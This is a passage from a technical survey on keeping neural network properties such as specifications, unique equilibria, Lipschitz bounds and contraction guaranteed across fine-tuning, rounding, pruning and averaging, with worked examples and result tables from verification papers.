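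The table gives the speedups over verification from scratch. A figure below 1 means that reuse made verification slower.

| Update | Speedup, five image classifiers | Speedup, aircraft collision-avoidance networks |
|---|---|---|
| Round weights to 16 bits | 1.9 to 4.4 | 9.5 |
| Round weights to 8 bits | 1.3 to 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Change every weight randomly by 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 | not tested |
| Change every weight randomly by 5% | 0.6 to 1.6 | not tested |
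| Change every weight randomly by 10% | 0.6 to 1.05 | not tested |

The gains come mostly from hard problems. In the best case, the old tree had 345 nodes and the reduced one had 14 leaves to check, and verification was 43 times faster. On easy problems, storing the tree takes slightly more time than it saves.

Olive, a successor to IVAN that appeared in April 2025, first checks the leaves that seem most likely to contain a violation. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tested pruning. IVAN was 1.6 to 2.9 times faster than starting afresh when 0.1% to 12% of the weights were removed. With 12% removed, Olive's average speedup was about 15 on one digit classifier and 35 on another. But nearly all of Olive's advantage over IVAN is on problems where the updated network violates the specification. When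 the specification still holds, every leaf has to be checked, so the order makes little difference.

Other verifiers use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which search for values that satisfy a set of logical and numerical constraints. The constraints describe the network and a violation of the specification, so the specification holds if no values satisfy them all. Existing incremental solvers are designed for problems where a few constraints are added or removed. Yang, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a weight update may change every constraint slightly. For each case it rules out, their solver, DeepInc, stores the neuron settings and the equation that led to a contradiction. After an update, it recomputes that equation with the new weights and checks whether the contradiction remains.

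In a small network from Yang and colleagues' paper, the output is 0.4 times one neuron plus 0.6 times another, and a violation needs an output of at least 0.3. If both neurons are inactive, the output is 0 however the weights change, so a violation remains impossible in this case. If one neuron is active, any contradiction depends on the values of the weights, and an update can remove it. DeepInc was faster in most of the experiments, sometimes by several orders of magnitude when the specification held both before and after the update. Where it was slower, the researchers found signs that a small change in the weights had substantially changed the network's behaviour.

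Some facts learned in an old proof cannot be carried over to a new network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) stores combinations of neuron settings that cannot lead to a violation and skips them in later searches, which makes verification up to 1.9 times faster. The proof that skipping them is safe requires the network to stay the same and the new question to be narrower than the old one. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also reuse work between questions about one fixed network. After a weight update, a combination that used to be impossible may become possible. IVAN avoids this problem because it reuses only the division into cases and proves each case again.

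Reusing cases therefore makes checking faster, but there is usually no guarantee before the check that the property still holds. The exception is a theorem by Ugare and colleagues about updates to the last layer. Suppose the old proof shows that cᵀy is at least M > 0, where y is the output vector and c is a fixed vector. Let η be the analyzer's upper bound on the length of the vector entering the last layer. If the update adds a matrix E to the last layer's weights, cᵀy changes by at most ‖c‖·‖E‖·η, where ‖E‖ is the square root of the sum of E's squared entries. The specification therefore still holds after any update with ‖E‖ ≤ M/(‖c‖·η). For example, if M = 2, ‖c‖ = 1 and η = 10, the limit on ‖E‖ is 0.2. They leave updates to earlier layers for future work.

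### An envelope over many networks

We can get a broader advance guarantee when the specification is an upper bound, such as "the output never exceeds c". Suppose that for every allowed input, a network N̂ outputs at least as much as the original network N. N̂ is then called an *over-approximation* of N. If N̂ never exceeds c, then neither does N, because N(x) ≤ N̂(x) ≤ c. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) uses this to verify a large network by verifying a smaller one. The same argument applies to updates. Once N̂ is verified, any update that keeps the network's output at or below N̂'s for every allowed input preserves the bound.

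To build N̂, Liu and colleagues first sort the hidden neurons by their effect on the output. Raising the value of an "inc" neuron raises the output, and lowering the value of a "dec" neuron raises it. They replace a neuron that has both effects with two copies, one of each type, and divide its outgoing connections between the copies. This at most doubles the network's size.

The Merge step then combines two inc neurons in the same layer into one. The new neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights, the larger bias (the constant added to a neuron's input), and the sum of each pair of outgoing weights. For dec neurons, it takes the smaller incoming weights and bias. The following example is based on one of theirs, with both inputs between 0 and 1:

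- The original neurons are v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) and v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2), and the output is 2v₁ + v₂.
- The merged network outputs 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2).

At (1, 1), the original network outputs 5 and the merged network outputs 15. The merged network's maximum is 18, so the original never exceeds 18 either. This bound requires non-negative inputs, since a larger weight on a negative input gives a smaller result. Inputs to layers after the first always meet this requirement because ReLU outputs are never negative.

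This envelope is too loose to prove a bound of 12, even though the original network's true maximum is only 10. Liu and colleagues' second step, Freeze, replaces an inc neuron with its largest possible value. Here v₁ is at most 2, so the frozen network outputs 4 + v₂, which never exceeds 10. If an envelope is too loose, their method undoes some of the merging and freezing and tries again. On standard benchmarks, it cut the running times of two exact verifiers by up to 86% and 78%, respectively.

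Now let an update change all the weights in the merged example, so that the output is a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ with new incoming weights and biases. The result stays below the merged network if

- in both neurons, the weight on x₁ is at most 4, the weight on x₂ is at most −1, and the bias is at most 2, and
- the positive numbers among a₁ and a₂ add up to at most 3.

The first condition ensures that neither v₁ nor v₂ exceeds V = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂ + 2). Since v₁ and v₂ are never negative, any term with a negative outgoing weight can only lower the output. The remaining terms add up to at most 3V, the merged network's output.

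Any update whose final weights are within these limits therefore preserves "the output never exceeds 18", with no need to run a verifier. The limits do not depend on the current weights, so they also apply after any number of updates. Averaging the weights of two networks within the limits gives another network within them. Pruning can break the limits, because although setting an outgoing weight to zero is always allowed, setting v₂'s incoming weight of −3 to zero violates the first condition.

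The same argument extends layer by layer to deeper networks if the envelope's weights keep the signs of the original ones. Weights and biases leading into an inc neuron or the output can be at most the envelope's, and those leading into a dec neuron must be at least the envelope's. By induction, every inc neuron then stays at or below its counterpart in the envelope, and every dec neuron stays at or above its counterpart. If a neuron was replaced by two copies, its incoming weights have both an upper and a lower bound. An envelope that keeps the original weights for both copies allows no change to them, so a useful envelope must set one bound above the original weights and the other below. This is possible only if the original network meets its specification by some margin.

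### Checking one layer at a time

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, apply the envelope idea to fine-tuning. They show that the specification carries over if the new network has the same over-approximation as the old one. They also reuse proofs that record, for each layer i, a set Sᵢ containing every value the layer can produce. In such a proof, the first layer maps the allowed inputs into S₁, each later layer maps Sᵢ₋₁ into Sᵢ, and the last set contains only allowed outputs. After an update, it is enough to check that these mappings still hold for the new layers. The checks are independent, so they can run in parallel.

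For instance, suppose a network computes h = ReLU(0.5x) and then y = 2h, with x between 0 and 1. The specification allows y between 0 and 1.3, and the old proof used the range 0 to 0.6 for h. If fine-tuning changes the weights to 0.55 and 2.1, the new h is at most 0.55, which is still within the old range. For any h in that range, the new y is at most 1.26, so the specification still holds. A slightly loose proof is easier to carry over than a tight one. If the old proof had used the tightest possible range for h, 0 to 0.5, the new h could fall outside it and the proof would not carry over.

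When a check fails for one layer, Cheng and Yan enlarge that layer's set and test whether a later layer's set still contains the result. They also allow a check to span several layers, which is slower but more precise. In the worst case, none of the old proof can be reused.

They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car whose network takes a camera image and chooses the next point to steer towards. They fine-tuned the network four times in a row, and the specification held each time. Checking the updated networks took 38%, 4%, 5% and 9% of the original time. These figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so the saving in total computation may be smaller. The proof covers only the layers after the convolutions that process the image, because verifiers could not handle the whole network. It therefore does not directly show which camera images are safe, and it relies on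 fine-tuning leaving the convolutions unchanged.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

The margin argument in the previous section needs a proved bound on how far an update can move any output. *Differential verification* can prove one by analysing the two networks together, because analysing them separately gives a loose bound. If each output lies between 0 and 1, separate analysis shows only that the difference lies between −1 and 1, even when the networks are identical.

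Differential verification instead tracks the difference through the layers. If a layer's weights change from W to W′ and its input changes from h to h′, then

Wh − W′h′ = W(h − h′) + (W − W′)h′.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of changing the current layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the difference stays small if the weights changed little.

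Suppose the old network computes h = ReLU(x) and y = 0.5h, the new one computes h′ = ReLU(0.98x) and y′ = 0.51h′, and x is between 0 and 1. Then h − h′ is between 0 and 0.02. The output difference y − y′ equals 0.5(h − h′) − 0.01h′, where the first term is between 0 and 0.01 and the second is between −0.0098 and 0, so the outputs differ by at most 0.01. Analyzing each network separately would give a bound of 0.5. The true maximum difference is 0.0002 because the two weight changes almost cancel, and bounding the two terms separately misses most of this cancellation.

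Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, credit the approach to Paulsen and colleagues and improve it in a tool called VeryDiff. The tool uses *zonotopes*, sets that record how several values depend on shared unknowns, so that related errors can cancel. It computes one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them. When the task was to prove that outputs differ by less than a given amount, VeryDiff's median speedup over other tools was above 10 times in eight of nine comparisons. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN, it was typically more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier.

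These gains disappear when both networks must always choose the same class. If no score moves by more than ε, the class is certain to stay the same only where the old network's top score exceeds the second-highest by more than 2ε. Any large region of inputs is likely to include points near a boundary between classes, where that lead is close to zero. Teuber and colleagues therefore require agreement only where the network is confident. With this weaker requirement, VeryDiff proved over four times as many cases as α,β-CROWN.

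Three papers from 2026 extend the method to other kinds of comparison. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* adapts VeryDiff to networks whose activation functions have been replaced with polynomials so that they can run on encrypted data. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* compares two runs of the same network. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues) also compares two runs, but splits into cases according to whether the difference at a neuron is positive or negative. In a test on 817 problems, this solved more problems, and solved them faster, than splitting on individual neurons. The method can still fail to prove a true specification.

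### How large the networks are

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The collision-avoidance networks that Ugare and colleagues used have 300 neurons each, and their largest image classifier has 9,508. Zhang and colleagues used networks of 512 to 6,756 neurons. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about 4.7 million neurons in its feed-forward layers alone, roughly 500 times as many as that image classifier. It also uses them again for every token.

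Language model architectures are a further obstacle because their attention layers multiply computed values together and they often use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. Fixing which neurons are active therefore does not make the network linear, so checking a finite list of cases does not give an exact answer. Ugare and colleagues note that for smooth functions such as tanh, splitting on neurons can tighten the bounds but cannot guarantee that verification will prove or disprove the property.

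## Stability guaranteed by the form of the weights

The proofs so far examine the weights of a finished network. A developer can instead choose, before training, a type of network for which a simple condition on the weights guarantees some property, and then compute the weights with a formula that always meets the condition. No later training step can break the property. The clearest example is a network that finds its output by solving an equation, where the guaranteed property is that the equation has exactly one solution.

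### Networks defined by an equation

Given an input x, an *equilibrium network* finds a vector z that satisfies

z = σ(Wz + Ux + b),

where W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and σ applies an activation function such as ReLU to each entry. A final layer turns z into the output. Each entry of z is the value of one neuron, and W holds the weights between neurons, which can form loops. An ordinary layered network is the special case in which W connects each layer only to the next, so we can compute the neurons in order.

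With loops, the equation may have no solution or several. For a single neuron, the equation is z = ReLU(wz + c), where c stands for Ux + b. If w = 2 and c = 1, the right side is always larger than z, so there is no solution. If w = 2 and c = −1, both z = 0 and z = 1 are solutions, and the output depends on where the solver starts. If w is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution for every c, namely c/(1 − w) when c is positive and 0 otherwise.

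### The monotonicity margin

The condition w < 1 extends to many neurons through the theory of monotone operators. A function F from vectors to vectors is a *monotone operator* if

(F(y) − F(z))ᵀ(y − z) ≥ 0 for all y and z.

It is *strongly monotone* with constant m > 0 if the left side is always at least m‖y − z‖². For a function of one number, monotone means it never decreases, and strongly monotone means its slope is at least m. In more dimensions, this condition differs from the monotonicity in earlier sections, where a larger input never gives a smaller output. For example, rotating the plane by 90 degrees is a monotone operator, because the change in output is always at right angles to the change in input, but it can turn an increase in one coordinate into a decrease in the other.

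*Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (Winston and Kolter, 2020) applies this theory to F(z) = (I − W)z − (Ux + b), where I is the identity matrix. If d = y − z, the left side of the inequality is dᵀ(I − W)d. The *monotonicity margin* m is the smallest value of this expression over all vectors d of length 1. It equals the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of I − W, which is the average of I − W and its transpose. With one neuron, m = 1 − w.

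*Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) gives a short proof that a positive margin rules out a second solution. Suppose y and z both solve the equation for the same x, and let d = y − z. The inputs to σ differ by Wd. Common activation functions never decrease and have a slope of at most 1, so each entry of d is either zero or has the same sign as the matching entry of Wd and is no larger in size. Multiplying each entry of d by the matching entry of Wd and adding up the products gives dᵀWd ≥ dᵀd, so dᵀ(I − W)d ≤ 0. But dᵀ(I − W)d is at least m‖d‖², and m is positive, so d must be zero.

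Finding the solution takes some care. Repeatedly replacing z with σ(Wz + Ux + b) may never settle. With w = −5 and c = 1, for example, it alternates between 0 and 1, although the only solution is 1/6. A damped solver goes only a fraction α of the way at each step. For ReLU, it replaces z with

ReLU((1 − α)z + α(Wz + Ux + b)).

If two starting points differ by d, then after one step they differ by at most the length of d − α(I − W)d, because ReLU never increases distances. The square of that length is

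‖d‖² − 2α dᵀ(I − W)d + α²‖(I − W)d‖² ≤ (1 − 2αm + α²L²)‖d‖²,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of F. When α is between 0 and 2m/L², the factor in brackets is below 1, so the solver converges to the same point from every start. This point solves the original equation, which proves that a solution exists. In the example, m and L are both 6, so α must be below 1/3, and α = 1/6 reaches the solution in one step.

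### A formula that keeps the margin positive

Winston and Kolter report that W often meets the condition when training starts and that training normally moves it outside. They therefore fix a positive number m and train two square matrices A and B, from which they compute

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ.

For any d, dᵀ(I − W)d equals m‖d‖² + ‖Ad‖² − dᵀ(B − Bᵀ)d. The last term is zero because dᵀBd and dᵀBᵀd are the same number. The margin is therefore at least m for every choice of A and B.

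The formula also covers every W with a margin of at least m. For any such W, the symmetric part of I − W, minus mI, has no negative eigenvalues, so we can write it as AᵀA. Setting B = (W − Wᵀ)/4 makes B − Bᵀ equal to the antisymmetric part of W.

Any training step on A and B therefore preserves the property, whatever the data, loss or step size. This is consistent with the earlier result that unrestricted fine-tuning preserves no property of interest, because no values of A and B give W a margin smaller than m. With one neuron, for example, w = 1 − m − a², which never exceeds 1 − m. The guarantee also covers rounding, pruning or averaging A and B, but not direct changes to W, such as adding an adapter or rounding W to save memory.

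Winston and Kolter compared their networks with neural ODEs, another type of network whose output is always unique. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network reached 74.0% accuracy, compared with 58.9% for the best neural ODE of the same size. A larger version reached 89.0%, somewhat below conventional deep networks. When they solved the equilibrium equation with a general root-finding method, training broke down within the first few passes through the data, with or without the restriction on W. In practice, therefore, the guarantee is useful only with a solver that relies on the margin.

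### Changing W directly

Suppose an update adds a matrix ΔW to W. The margin then falls by at most the *spectral norm* ‖ΔW‖₂, the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector. For any d of length 1,

dᵀ(I − W − ΔW)d = dᵀ(I − W)d − dᵀΔWd ≥ m − ‖ΔW‖₂.

The equation therefore keeps exactly one solution after any update with ‖ΔW‖₂ < m, whether it comes from fine-tuning, rounding or another source. Like the safe distance of 0.141 in the two-weight example, this limit applies to one network, and successive updates can together exceed it. After each update, we can compute the new margin exactly with one eigenvalue calculation. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons, so it avoids the exponential worst case of checking a ReLU network's outputs.

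Developers can build the limit into an adapter. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) gives a formula for low-rank adapters whose spectral norm never exceeds a chosen value, however long training lasts. The paper applies the formula to language and vision models, partly to keep fine-tuning from erasing earlier abilities. For an equilibrium network, choosing a value below m would guarantee a unique solution.

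The uniqueness argument also bounds how far the solution moves when W changes by ΔW. Let z be the old solution, z′ the new one and d = z′ − z. The inputs to σ differ by Wd + ΔWz′, so m‖d‖² ≤ dᵀΔWz′, and therefore ‖d‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂‖z′‖/m. With one neuron, w = 0.5 and c = 1, the solution is 2. Raising w to 0.6 moves it to 2.5, and the bound is 0.1 × 2.5/0.5 = 0.5, which equals the actual change.

Averaging two weight matrices with positive margins keeps the margin positive. If the margins are m₁ and m₂ and the matrices are averaged in proportions t and 1 − t, then dᵀ(I − W)d for the averaged matrix is the same average of the two original values, so the new margin is at least tm₁ + (1 − t)m₂. Averaging A and B instead also keeps the margin positive, but it can give a different network. For example, with one neuron and m = 0.1, a = 1 and a = −1 both give w = −0.1. Averaging the two weights equally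 leaves w = −0.1, while averaging the two values of a gives a = 0 and therefore w = 0.9.

Deleting a neuron removes its row and column from W. The new margin is the smallest value of dᵀ(I − W)d over unit vectors d whose entry for that neuron is zero. The margin cannot fall, because the old margin was the minimum over all unit vectors, including these.

Deleting a single weight is riskier. The matrix W = [[0, a], [−a, 0]] has a symmetric part of zero because a and −a cancel, so its margin is 1 for any a. Setting only −a to zero removes that cancellation and leaves a margin of 1 − a/2, which is −0.5 for a = 3.

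Distillation creates a new network, so the old network's margin is irrelevant. The new network has a unique solution if its own weights guarantee one.

### A negative margin does not prove failure

The pruned matrix [[0, 3], [0, 0]] has a negative margin, but its equation still has exactly one solution. The second neuron no longer depends on the first, so we can compute the second and then the first. A positive margin is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a unique solution.

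Revay and colleagues give a weaker condition that covers such cases. In the uniqueness proof, they multiply each neuron's inequality by its own positive number before adding the inequalities. Uniqueness follows if, for some choice of these numbers, 2Λ − ΛW − WᵀΛ has only positive eigenvalues, where Λ is the diagonal matrix that holds the numbers. For the pruned matrix, 1 and 3 work. Every layered network without loops meets the condition, and a slightly longer formula with free parameters produces all the matrices that do.

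Averaging doesn't preserve this weaker condition. The matrices [[0, 3], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [3, 0]] both meet it, but their average, [[0, 1.5], [1.5, 0]], does not. If Ux + b is −0.5 for both neurons, the averaged network has two solutions, (0, 0) and (1, 1). So averaging preserves a positive margin, which implies a unique solution, but it doesn't preserve uniqueness itself.

Pruning can also destroy uniqueness. W = [[−3, 2], [2, −2]] has a margin of about 1.4. If we delete the −3, which is the first neuron's connection to itself, both (0, 0) and (3, 2) are now solutions when Ux + b is (−1, 0).

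A different sufficient condition is better suited to pruning. Each neuron's weight from itself, plus the absolute values of its weights from the other neurons, must total less than 1. Deleting a connection between two different neurons can only lower these totals, so the condition still holds. The condition also guarantees that the solution is unique. If there were two solutions, then at the neuron where they differ most, the input would have to differ by at least as much as the value, but the condition makes the difference in input smaller. The damped solver also converges if α is small enough.

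| Update to W | Positive margin | Row totals below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average two matrices that have the property | preserves | preserves |
| Delete a neuron | preserves | preserves |
| Delete a connection between two neurons | can fail: [[0, 3], [−3, 0]] | preserves |
| Delete a neuron's connection to itself | can fail: [[−3, 2], [2, −2]] | can fail: same example |
| Add ΔW | preserves if ‖ΔW‖₂ < m | preserves if no row's total rises to 1 |

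The row condition is more restrictive in other ways. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, study the corresponding condition for systems that change continuously over time, and measure how restrictive it is for linear systems with two variables. A system that oscillates quickly while settling slowly cannot meet the condition, even after a change of variables. For example, the matrix [[0, 3], [−3, 0]] gives a system with eigenvalues −1 ± 3i, but the condition requires the imaginary part to be no larger in magnitude than the real part.

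### Rounding a trained equilibrium network

*Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (Li, Leong and Chaffey, 2026) tested the bound ‖ΔW‖₂ < m on a 100-neuron network that classifies handwritten digits. Before rounding, the network had a margin of 0.227 and an accuracy of 98.22%. The solver had up to 2,000 steps to converge.

| Bits per weight | ‖ΔW‖₂ divided by m | Margin after rounding | Solver |
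|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.36 | not reported | did not converge |
| 4 | 2.66 | −0.142 | did not converge |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.045 | about 1,730 steps |
| 8 | 0.15 | at least 0.192 | about 450 steps |
| 32 (original) | 0 | 0.227 | 424 steps |

At 5 bits the bound guarantees nothing, but the actual margin stayed positive and the solver converged, though about four times more slowly. At 4 bits the solver failed, but this doesn't prove that the equation lacks a unique solution, because the solver is guaranteed to converge only when the margin is positive. Li and colleagues call a positive margin "necessary and sufficient" for a well-defined network, but the pruned matrix above shows that it isn't necessary.

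Guaranteeing stability before seeing the rounded weights takes more bits. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, h, so the change to an n × n weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most nh. For 100 neurons and weights between −1 and 1, this bound is 0.39 at 8 bits and 0.195 at 9 bits, so it guarantees stability only at 9 bits or more. The measured norm at 8 bits was just 0.035, because rounding errors mostly point in different directions.

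The bound on how much the solution changes was also loose. At 8 bits it allows a relative change of 18%. In tests that also rounded U and b, at 6 to 16 bits, the actual change was 3 to 10 times smaller than the bound on every sample.

Li and colleagues recovered 4-bit weights by training a network from scratch with rounding included in each step. The network's margin was 0.184 before rounding and 0.006 after, and its accuracy was 96.78%. This works because the gradient equation has the same margin as the output equation, so if one solver converges, the other does too.

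### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

A positive margin also limits the network's sensitivity to its input. If the input changes by Δx, the uniqueness argument gives m‖d‖² ≤ dᵀUΔx, so z moves by at most (‖U‖₂/m)‖Δx‖. Training can still make U or the output layer arbitrarily large, so a positive margin alone doesn't keep the network's Lipschitz constant below a fixed limit.

Revay and colleagues extend their formula to guarantee any chosen limit γ by subtracting terms from W that depend on U, on the output weights and on γ. They measured the resulting loss of accuracy on handwritten digits. The last column gives the error when an attacker can change each image by a distance of up to 5.

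| Guaranteed limit on the Lipschitz constant | Test error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| none, W unrestricted | 2.1% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 0.4 | 4.4% | 16.1% |
| 0.2 | 7.4% | 14.4% |

A moderate limit on the Lipschitz constant had almost no effect on the error on unaltered images, but a strict one more than tripled it. The unrestricted network, whose Lipschitz constant was at least 239, was no more accurate than the one with limit 5.

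For ordinary layered networks, the simplest method is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and so does the whole network. But this excludes many networks that meet this limit overall because one layer shrinks distances that another stretches. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) gives a formula that excludes fewer networks by having neighbouring layers share free parameters. The formula produces exactly the networks that pass the most accurate efficient test known. Some networks within the limit still fail that test, because computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard.

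Averaging the weights of such networks can break the Lipschitz bound. In the two-layer network w₂·ReLU(w₁x), the weights (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both give a Lipschitz constant of 1, but their average, (2.125, 2.125), gives about 4.5. Averaging preserved the bound in the first section's linear model because that model has only one layer. Averaging the free parameters in Wang and Manchester's formula also preserves the bound, though it produces a different network from averaging the weights.

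*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) instead leaves the weights free and enforces the limit as a constraint during training. The computation required by the exact version grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so the paper also proposes a version that needs less computation because it checks the constraint on random subspaces. With either version, anyone who fine-tunes the network later has to enforce the constraint again.

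### Networks with memory

A neural network used as a controller or speech recogniser often carries a state from one time step to the next. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) describes networks of this kind that are guaranteed to be *contracting*. If two copies of a contracting network start in different states and receive the same inputs, the distance between their states after t steps is at most Kρᵗ times the initial distance, for some constants K and ρ with ρ below 1. The effect of an error in the initial state therefore shrinks towards zero.

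The map x → ax + b from the first section is stable when |a| < 1. Setting a = tanh θ keeps a between −1 and 1 for every real θ, so no training step on θ can make the map unstable. For the full network, Revay and colleagues start with an unconstrained matrix X and form XᵀX + εI, whose eigenvalues are all positive. They compute the network's weights from blocks of this matrix so that its positive eigenvalues guarantee contraction. The networks built this way include every stable linear system and every ordinary layered network.

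Averaging the final weights can again destroy stability. The state-update matrices [[0, 3], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [3, 0]] each send every state to zero within two steps, but their average multiplies the state (1, 1) by 1.5 at every step. Revay and colleagues also write each network in a redundant form, in which an extra matrix multiplies the next state. The condition for contraction is convex in this form, so averaging all its matrices across contracting networks gives another contracting network.

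The main practical drawback is that the network must solve an equation at every time step. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) replaces the equilibrium layer with an ordinary layered network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Across five tasks, the new networks ran 14 to 46 times faster. They were slightly worse at modelling the vibrations of a fighter jet and at classifying photographs pixel by pixel, but better at estimating the state of a chemical reaction. The version with a guaranteed Lipschitz limit omits direct linear connections from input to output, which may make it less flexible when the limit is tight.

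These methods apply to language models only in part. Barbara and colleagues note that attention layers have no equivalent equilibrium layer, although versions of attention with a bounded Lipschitz constant exist. Some recurrent language models already use formulas that stabilize their internal state, which can otherwise diverge on long texts. Such a formula must be part of the design, because applying it to a finished model generally changes what the model computes.

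A stable network can be part of an unstable system. Suppose a machine's state x becomes 0.5x + u at each step, where u is the controller's output. The controller u = x has no memory, so it is trivially contracting, but the combined system multiplies x by 1.5 at each step. If the controller's Lipschitz constant is below 0.5, the combined system is always contracting. A formula that guarantees this bound therefore keeps the whole system contracting during fine-tuning, provided the description of the machine is accurate. Rounding is less well understood, and Li and colleagues list the effect of quantization on recurrent equilibrium networks as an open question.

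### Stable outputs can be wrong

None of these properties requires the output to be correct. Reversing the sign of every weight and constant in the output layer leaves the margin, the Lipschitz constant and contraction unchanged, but a controller that turned left would now turn right. A positive margin excludes almost no behaviour. If W = 0, the margin is 1 and the network is an ordinary one with a single hidden layer, which with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. Fine-tuning can therefore keep the margin positive and still make the network violate almost any specification of its outputs.

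Accuracy on new data needs a separate statistical argument. *A Generalization Bound for a Family of Implicit Networks* (Wu Fung and Berkels, 2024) bounds the difference between the average loss on the training data and on new data, for a family that includes equilibrium networks with a positive margin. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples and grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so it is informative only when the examples greatly outnumber the parameters. Winston and Kolter's smallest networks had more than 80,000 parameters, while the standard set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images.

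A Lipschitz limit makes it easier to check a specification after each update. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1, the formula guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the output must never be negative. Every input is within 0.1 of one of the six points 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the output is at least 0.1 at all six, it can't be negative anywhere in between, so six evaluations are enough to prove the specification for the updated network. With five inputs, as in the collision-avoidance example, the same spacing takes 6⁵ = 7,776 evaluations and requires an output of at least 0.224 at each point. An image of 784 pixels would take about 10⁶¹⁰ evaluations.

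## Keeping updates inside a certified region of weights

To guarantee anything about outputs, we must derive a restriction on the weights from the output specification. One approach is to prove once that every weight vector in some region meets the specification, and then keep every later update inside that region. The guarantee holds for any data and any training algorithm because it depends only on where the weights end up. The weight limits derived from an over-approximating network define such a region.

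*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm et al.) develops the idea into a general method. An *update mechanism* is any procedure that takes the current weights θ and a new dataset and returns a change u to the weights. A score φ measures how badly the network does on one example of the original task, and in the paper's experiments the average of φ is the error rate. A mechanism is δ-safe if, for every possible new dataset, the updated network's average φ on the original task is at most δ. The definition sets no requirement for the new task, since an adversary might have chosen the new data.

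A *certified region* T is a connected set of weight vectors that contains θ, and every vector in it has an average φ of at most δ. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call it a locally invariant domain. Any training method becomes δ-safe if we follow it with *projection*, which replaces proposed weights outside T with the nearest point in T. The projection can be approximate as long as it returns a point in T, since every point in T meets the same bound.

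Training then minimises the loss on the new task, subject to the constraint that the weights stay in T. Enlarging T can improve the best available solution and cannot make it worse.

### Boxes and clipping

The simplest region to work with is a box, which has a lower and an upper limit for each weight. Projection onto a box is clipping, where a weight above its upper limit moves down to that limit and a weight below its lower limit moves up to that limit.

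Suppose the two-weight model from the first section, with w = (0.4, 0.3), must score at least 0.5 at the point (1, 1). If the box allows w₁ to move by up to a and w₂ by up to b in either direction, the lowest score in the box is 0.7 − a − b, so a + b can be at most 0.2. The area, 4ab, is largest when a and b are both 0.1. The largest box therefore runs from 0.3 to 0.5 for w₁ and from 0.2 to 0.4 for w₂.

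Suppose training on new data would change the weights to (0.1, 0.9). Clipping changes this to (0.3, 0.4), which scores 0.7, even though the unclipped weights were already safe, with a score of 1.0. Some of the unnecessary clipping comes from making the box symmetric. Raising a weight never lowers this score, so we could drop the upper limits, and clipping would then give (0.3, 0.9). The rest comes from using a box at all, because a box limits each weight separately and so can't allow w₁ to fall only when w₂ rises enough to compensate. Any box that contains both (0.4, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.9) also contains (0.1, 0.3), which scores only 0.4.

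The box stays fixed, so the guarantee holds after any number of updates. The two steps of length 0.14 that broke the specification in the first section take the weights to about (0.202, 0.102), and clipping moves them back to (0.3, 0.2), where the score is exactly 0.5.

Anyone can check whether a finished network lies in the box by comparing each weight with its two limits. As with the limits from an over-approximating network, averaging two networks in the box gives another network in the box, but rounding or pruning can move a weight outside its limits.

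Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could release a model together with its box, so that customers can fine-tune it without losing the certified behaviour. They also cite US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that allow pre-planned updates to medical devices if the developer can show in advance that the updates are safe. If the weights are public, customers could fine-tune the model without clipping the weights to the box, so staying inside it would have to be a condition of use.

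### Bounding every network in a box

The two-weight model is simple enough that we can find its worst case by hand. For larger networks, *interval bound propagation* computes guaranteed limits on the output by passing intervals, instead of single numbers, through the layers. We multiply two intervals by computing the four products of their endpoints and keeping the smallest and the largest. We add two intervals by adding their lower endpoints together and their upper endpoints together. ReLU never decreases, so we can apply it to each endpoint separately.

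Suppose a network computes h = ReLU(w₁x) and y = w₂h, both weights lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and x = 1. Then h lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and y lies between 0.81 and 1.21.

For whole matrices, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a faster rule that works with midpoints and half-widths. In this example it gives 1 ± (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01), a slightly looser range of 0.79 to 1.21. The full calculation takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

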